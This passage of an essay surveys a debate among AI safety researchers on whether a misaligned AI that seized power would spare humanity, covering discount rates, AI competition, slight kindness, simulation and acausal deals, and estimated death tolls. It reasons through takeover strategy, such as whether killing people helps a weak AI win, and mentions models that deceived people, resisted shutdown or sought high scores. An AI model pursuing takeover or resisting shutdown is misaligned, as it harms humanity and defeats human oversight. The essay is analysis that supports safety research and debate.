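Ord's rate also assumes that the AI is patient and has no competitors. Greenblatt made an exception for an AI that would lose much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. Even an AI that discounted the future by only 1% a year would lose about one part in 1,200 by waiting a month, 50 million times as much as a patient one. It would also place almost no value on other galaxies, since anything 2,000 years away would be worth about two billionths as much to it as the same thing now. Nearby matter, including the Earth, would therefore make up far more of what it wanted.

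Programmers commonly build time discounts into the training of AIs that learn from rewards, although an AI needn't adopt the discount in its own goals. Greenblatt adds that impatience makes a takeover less likely. By the time an impatient AI had won, it would value much less of what it had gained, so it would have more reason to accept a deal with humans instead.

An AI might also care a little about humans but never act on it. Human organisations are bad at tiny tasks unrelated to their main work, because organising them takes more effort than anyone thinks they are worth. Greenblatt thought an AI running a vast industrial expansion might do better, and considered such neglect plausible but unlikely.

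A weak AI faces a different calculation because it could lose everything. If killing people raised its chance of winning by one percentage point, that would matter 600 million times as much to it as avoiding a month's delay. Greenblatt doubted that mass killing would always help, since human coups are often surprisingly bloodless and an AI that started killing early might provoke a stronger response than one that gathered power slowly. A commenter objected that coup leaders need people to rule over, while an AI wouldn't. That removes one reason for restraint, but the AI would still have to consider how people would respond.

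An AI could lose even more by sparing humanity if it were competing with another AI. If two equally matched AIs were each doubling their industry every month and one paused for a month to protect people, it would end up half the size of the other, with a third of the total instead of a half. It would have lost a sixth of everything, ten billion times what an AI with no competitor would lose from the same pause. If the two could make a binding agreement to pause together, the loss would fall back to one part in 60 billion, so Greenblatt counts an industrial race as an exception only where the AIs can't coordinate.

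Christiano thought conflict of this kind was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He gave two other reasons, that weak AIs might kill people during the takeover and that an AI might want something other than as many resources as possible. Such an AI might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, be in a hurry to colonise space, or not like humans very much. He thought an indifferent AI might also kill people incidentally for resources, but that this was less likely than any of the other three reasons.

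Soares answered that he didn't expect drawn-out fights over resources. He thought a single AI with a decisive advantage would end such fights quickly, and he attributed the disagreement to how hard that advantage is to gain. If he is right, Christiano's leading cause of death becomes much less likely. But an AI that won that quickly would also give up the least by sparing people. At the speeds Christiano attributes to MIRI, the delay might be only a few hours, and each hour would reduce what the AI gains by one part in 44 trillion. Soares's forecast of extinction therefore depends more on what the AI cares about if its victory is fast and complete.

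## Whether an AI would care a little, or be paid to

An AI might spare humanity because it cares about people a little, or because someone else cares about them and offers the AI something in return for sparing them. Christiano thinks these possibilities are likely enough that nobody should be confident of extinction. Soares thinks the first is almost as hard to bring about as full alignment, and he gives the second little weight.

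### The case for a little kindness

In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argued that humanity would give far more than a trillionth of its resources to things people barely care about, such as protecting the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that probably don't exist. He knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would make anyone confident an AI wouldn't care even that much.

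In a separate exchange with Soares, Christiano defined the kindness he had in mind as caring about whatever weak agents happen to exist and wanting them to get what they themselves want. He measured an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend on this, and put humanity's share at well over a millionth. Humans are only one example, but they are the only minds of this sort anyone has observed, so he found it odd to be 90% sure that AIs would be a million times less kind.

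He also argued that the messier an AI's preferences are, the more likely it is that a few of them are kind. If its values consisted of a trillion unrelated wishes, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kind, the chance of at least one kind wish would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻¹²)^(10¹²), or about 63%. If the wishes all came from one source, so that either all or none of them were kind, the chance would be one in a trillion. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, but training puts almost no pressure on an AI to lose a trait that uses so little of its resources.

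Yudkowsky had attributed human kindness to about ten accidents of our history. For example, people needed to trade favours, and they couldn't keep exact track of who was related to whom. He thought AI training wouldn't repeat these accidents. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion. If ten separate accidents each made humans a little kinder, other histories would probably include similar accidents, and the combined effect of many small causes varies less than the effect of a single cause. In AI training, for instance, AIs learn by imitating people who are often kind, and developers reward them for seeming kind.

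Christiano conceded that evolution shaped humans while they were not very smart, whereas developers keep training AIs as the AIs get smarter. If kindness often reduces an AI's reward, training will eventually remove it.

Another participant asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of cruelty. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want, and his 50% estimate for billions of deaths allows for this. But he saw little in training that would reward spite. His argument is good reason to doubt that an AI would almost certainly be indifferent, but we can't infer from one species whether the chance that it would care slightly is 80% or 20%.

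### The right kind of care

Soares's fullest answer is in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky deny that alignment is a single scale on which an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is 95% nice. They also distinguish giving an AI some human values from giving it all of them at a low weight. An AI with all of them might look after people once it had satisfied its stronger preferences, but an AI with every human value except a love of novelty might repeat the same best day forever.

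They doubt that AIs would acquire wishes from everything they read about, a habit they suspect is peculiar to humans. They argue that even if an AI did acquire a slight wish for free people to get what they want, its other wishes would interfere, and it would probably want to alter the people it kept, as Soares had already suggested in 2023. This responds directly to the argument from messiness, since an AI with more wishes is more likely to have a kind one but also has more wishes that could distort it.

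An AI could also interpret "people getting what they want" in many bad ways. Soares and Yudkowsky give some illustrations, which they don't intend as predictions. The AI might grant every request until somebody asked for humanity's destruction. It might keep people apart to prevent that, and let most of them ruin their lives with careless wishes. It might satisfy cruel desires as readily as loving ones, or enforce the morals of the 2020s for ever. It might count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them, since they are the most numerous animals.

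Most of the examples aren't evidence for extinction. Humanity dies out in the first and might in the last, but in the others people survive, in conditions that range from stifling to horrible. Anyone deciding whether to build such an AI should care a great deal about those conditions.

Soares does answer Christiano in the separate exchange. He argues that an agent can care about something and still spend nothing on it if a better option is available. He might pay $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. Similarly, an AI that slightly liked human-like beings might replace us with ones it liked more.

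That argument works against an AI that values humanity as a type. It is much weaker against kindness as Christiano defines it, because people don't want to be replaced and a kind agent would take that into account. Christiano replied that most people would try helping in another way if they found that some creatures hated their help. Another participant added that anyone afraid of ruining an alien species could just leave it alone.

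Soares shifted his view a little, saying the conversation had made him more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep people around and warp them instead of killing them. He wasn't sure he would put the probability of people ending up dead above 90%, which is less certain than the title of the 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

A commenter under the 2023 essay suggested that an AI with values loosely drawn from human culture might respect the boundaries of any being whose welfare matters morally, which demands less of the AI than kindness does. It wouldn't value humans as such or want to create them if none existed, and it would treat octopus people the same way. But it would leave existing humans alone, even if they got only a virtual world in a tiny corner of the universe. The commenter thought this restraint could survive self-improvement, because an AI with scruples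 would build successors that respected those scruples.

The proposal avoids the problem of better replacements, since it protects only beings who already exist. It is weaker on the takeover, because an AI that has seized all power from humans has already overridden them. The AI's respect for boundaries would have to allow conquest but forbid killing.

### Language models as evidence

One commenter asked Soares why language models, which already seem to care more than a little about people, didn't count against his view. He answered that they show some understanding of human values, which he had always expected of a capable AI, but that a model can predict how a caring person sounds without caring itself. If a model did care about something, he expected it to care about near-substitutes for what people value, which would diverge from human values when a superintelligence pursued them to extremes.

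The commenter replied that fine-tuned models, which developers have trained further to favour some responses over others, are no longer pure text predictors and so value some kinds of text more. Soares compared them to monkeys, which are good at spreading their genes but have no concept of genetic fitness, so nobody could easily make them pursue it. A model that voices moral intuitions, he argued, might likewise lack any clean concept of what would make the future good. The commenter answered that monkeys can't understand fitness at all, whereas language models seem to grasp human concepts about as well as people do.

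Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* supports the commenter on this point. Carlsmith published it in November 2025, when he was about to join the AI company Anthropic. He argues that natural selection couldn't aim human motives at genetic fitness because humans had no concept of it until recently. But AIs learn what honesty and harmlessness mean early in training, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives.

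Carlsmith adds that fairly basic training has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. He thinks people who treat each alarming incident as evidence should also take into account that there haven't been more of them. When models had deceived people or resisted shutdown, they had mostly done so for goals humans could recognise. But he finds it plausible that their motives are very strange underneath, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AIs smarter than humans.

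Other evidence is less encouraging. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that models have shown signs of seeking whatever makes training favour them, such as high scores. It proposes that developers satisfy such wishes as long as the AI behaves safely. An AI that wanted only high scores would be indifferent to people in the way Soares supposes, but it might also be content with very little.

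Good behaviour by AIs today is also weaker evidence about how they would act after a takeover, because a takeover would mean the good behaviour hadn't lasted. A reader of Greenblatt's notes on the Redwood Research site estimated a chance of about 1% that training would make such an AI care about people, arguing that if developers had managed to instil real care, there would probably have been no takeover. That seems too pessimistic, because an AI could fall far short of full alignment and still care slightly. Christiano pointed out that humans developed some kindness even though evolution made no effort to produce it.

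How close an AI's values must come to ours depends partly on how fragile value is. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, wants a more rigorous argument that value is fragile, and worries that the usual example, an AI that wants only paperclips, prejudges the question. An AI with slightly wrong ideas of helpfulness and honesty would differ from us much less than that one.

In the 2025 essay he accepts the claim for AIs that pursue long-term outcomes as hard as they can, but doubts it holds for motives that rule out certain actions. He compares recognising a cat in an unusual photograph with making the most catlike image possible. A slightly wrong concept of a cat is usually good enough for the first task, but may fail badly at the second.

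Carlsmith uses the comparison to argue that AIs with strange motives might still refuse to seize power. It also supports the proposal about boundaries, because an AI following a rule against killing people needs to recognise only people and killing, not everything that makes a human life good. The rule could still fail if an AI finds a route to its goal that the rule doesn't cover, which Carlsmith worries about elsewhere in the essay. For example, an AI that wouldn't kill anyone directly might let the climate kill people.

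### Payment from elsewhere

Even an indifferent AI might spare people if somebody paid it to. In the simplest case, the buyers are aliens. An AI spreading through space might meet other civilisations, and if any of them valued human survival, it could trade them living humans or stored copies. One commenter asked why aliens would want humans in a zoo any more than the AI would, then suggested that because there are many more aliens, some might care even if the average one didn't.

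The reader on the Redwood Research site gave all deals with aliens, including deals between parties that never meet, a 5–10% chance of keeping people alive. The aliens would have to mind the loss of humans so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for it, which takes more than general kindness.

An AI's reward for sparing humans could also come from simulators. If humans or other evolved beings keep control of their AIs in some other part of reality, they could simulate young AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, and reward those that show mercy. An AI that had really won couldn't be sure it wasn't one of the simulated AIs. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted online in 2007, and defends it against Soares.

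If half of all civilisations kept control and each ran two such simulations, there would be two simulated victors for every real one. An AI that knew nothing else should then think it two-thirds likely that it was in a simulation. But much lower odds might be enough. Let p be the chance of being in a simulation, c the share of its resources that a real victor loses by sparing people, and r the share of a universe that the simulators offer. Sparing people is the better bet if

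pr > (1 − p)c.

If c is a billionth and p is only 1%, r has to be more than about a ten-millionth.

Soares objects that this relies on the charity of beings who have plenty of other things to buy. He asks why they would pay for humans rather than, say, giant gold obelisks. Greenblatt replies that a tiny fraction of them would be enough if each spent a non-trivial share of their resources. The low price does weaken Soares's objection, but the buyers must still want these particular humans to survive, and they must have kept control of their own AIs. If hardly any of them kept control, the AI will be offered little.

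Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a way for agents to cooperate without a meeting or a simulation. For example, suppose identical twins in separate rooms are each deciding whether to betray the other. Each can expect the other to make the same choice, so each has a reason to cooperate, although neither can influence the other. In a large enough universe, an AI might have many distant counterparts that reason much as it does. A comment under *Acausal normalcy* describes ECL as cooperation only with agents whose decisions are linked to one's own in this way. If the AI protects something that distant civilisations value, that is evidence that agents who reason like it are protecting what it values. Christiano thought this would give an AI a reason to care very slightly about anything that matters a lot to any evolved civilisation.

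Soares said ECL had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely, but he had not yet written out why. It does rest on strong assumptions about the AI, which must act on what its own choice suggests about the choices of strangers, and must reason enough like them for its choice to be evidence of theirs. Greenblatt also worried that an AI might not think about such bargains until it had already killed people.

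Another commenter said this kind of argument reeked of giving up, since people rely on helpful aliens only when they have no hope of solving the problem themselves. Greenblatt agreed that depending on such help would be insane. That is a good reason to keep working on alignment, but it isn't evidence about whether anyone would pay an AI to spare us.

### How many people would die

All the estimates below are judgements. Christiano's and Greenblatt's assume that a takeover has happened. Christiano gave a 50% chance of billions of deaths. He also said the chance that an AI cares about people at all could plausibly be as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

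In the 2023 thread, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that the AI would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that in that case it would kill everyone, which makes extinction about 33% likely. He later edited the comment to lower his estimates to about a 20% chance that it would kill more than 99% of people and a 40% chance that it would kill more than half.

His 2025 notes for Redwood Research break the risk down by cause. Expected deaths are the average number of deaths across possible outcomes, weighted by how likely he thinks each outcome is.

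| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die; expected deaths about 30% |
| An AI that wants people dead or drastically altered | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 5% | Expected deaths about 25% |

Together these lead him to estimate about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths to about 50% of people. He counts altering people against their will as death if they would consider it as bad as dying.

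The figures for industrial expansion depend mainly on whether the AI has any motive to spare people, either from its own values or because it is paid to. Greenblatt thinks it 85% likely that the AI has at least a small motive, and 80% likely that a small one would be enough. Together these give about a 70% chance that people survive this stage, which he adjusts slightly upwards, partly because some AIs would care more than a little. The reader on the same site put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10–15%, which alone would lower the 70% to between 8% and 12%.

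A commenter on Greenblatt's notes put expected deaths at about 89%. The commenter argued that people would fight back as the oceans boiled, so the AI would either lose or set out to exterminate them. The commenter also argued that few AIs would care enough about people to take power without killing them, but not enough to mind billions of accidental deaths afterwards.

The commenter started from odds that covered futures both with and without a takeover. They gave a 29% chance that everyone dies or only a few survive in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% do. Leaving out the last group and assuming that half of people die in the middle one gives (29 + 4) ÷ 37, or 89%. The commenter seems to have reached the figure this way, and the calculation assumes that no future in the last group involves a takeover. If takeovers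 made up 10 of those 63 percentage points, the expected share of people killed in a takeover would fall to about 70%.
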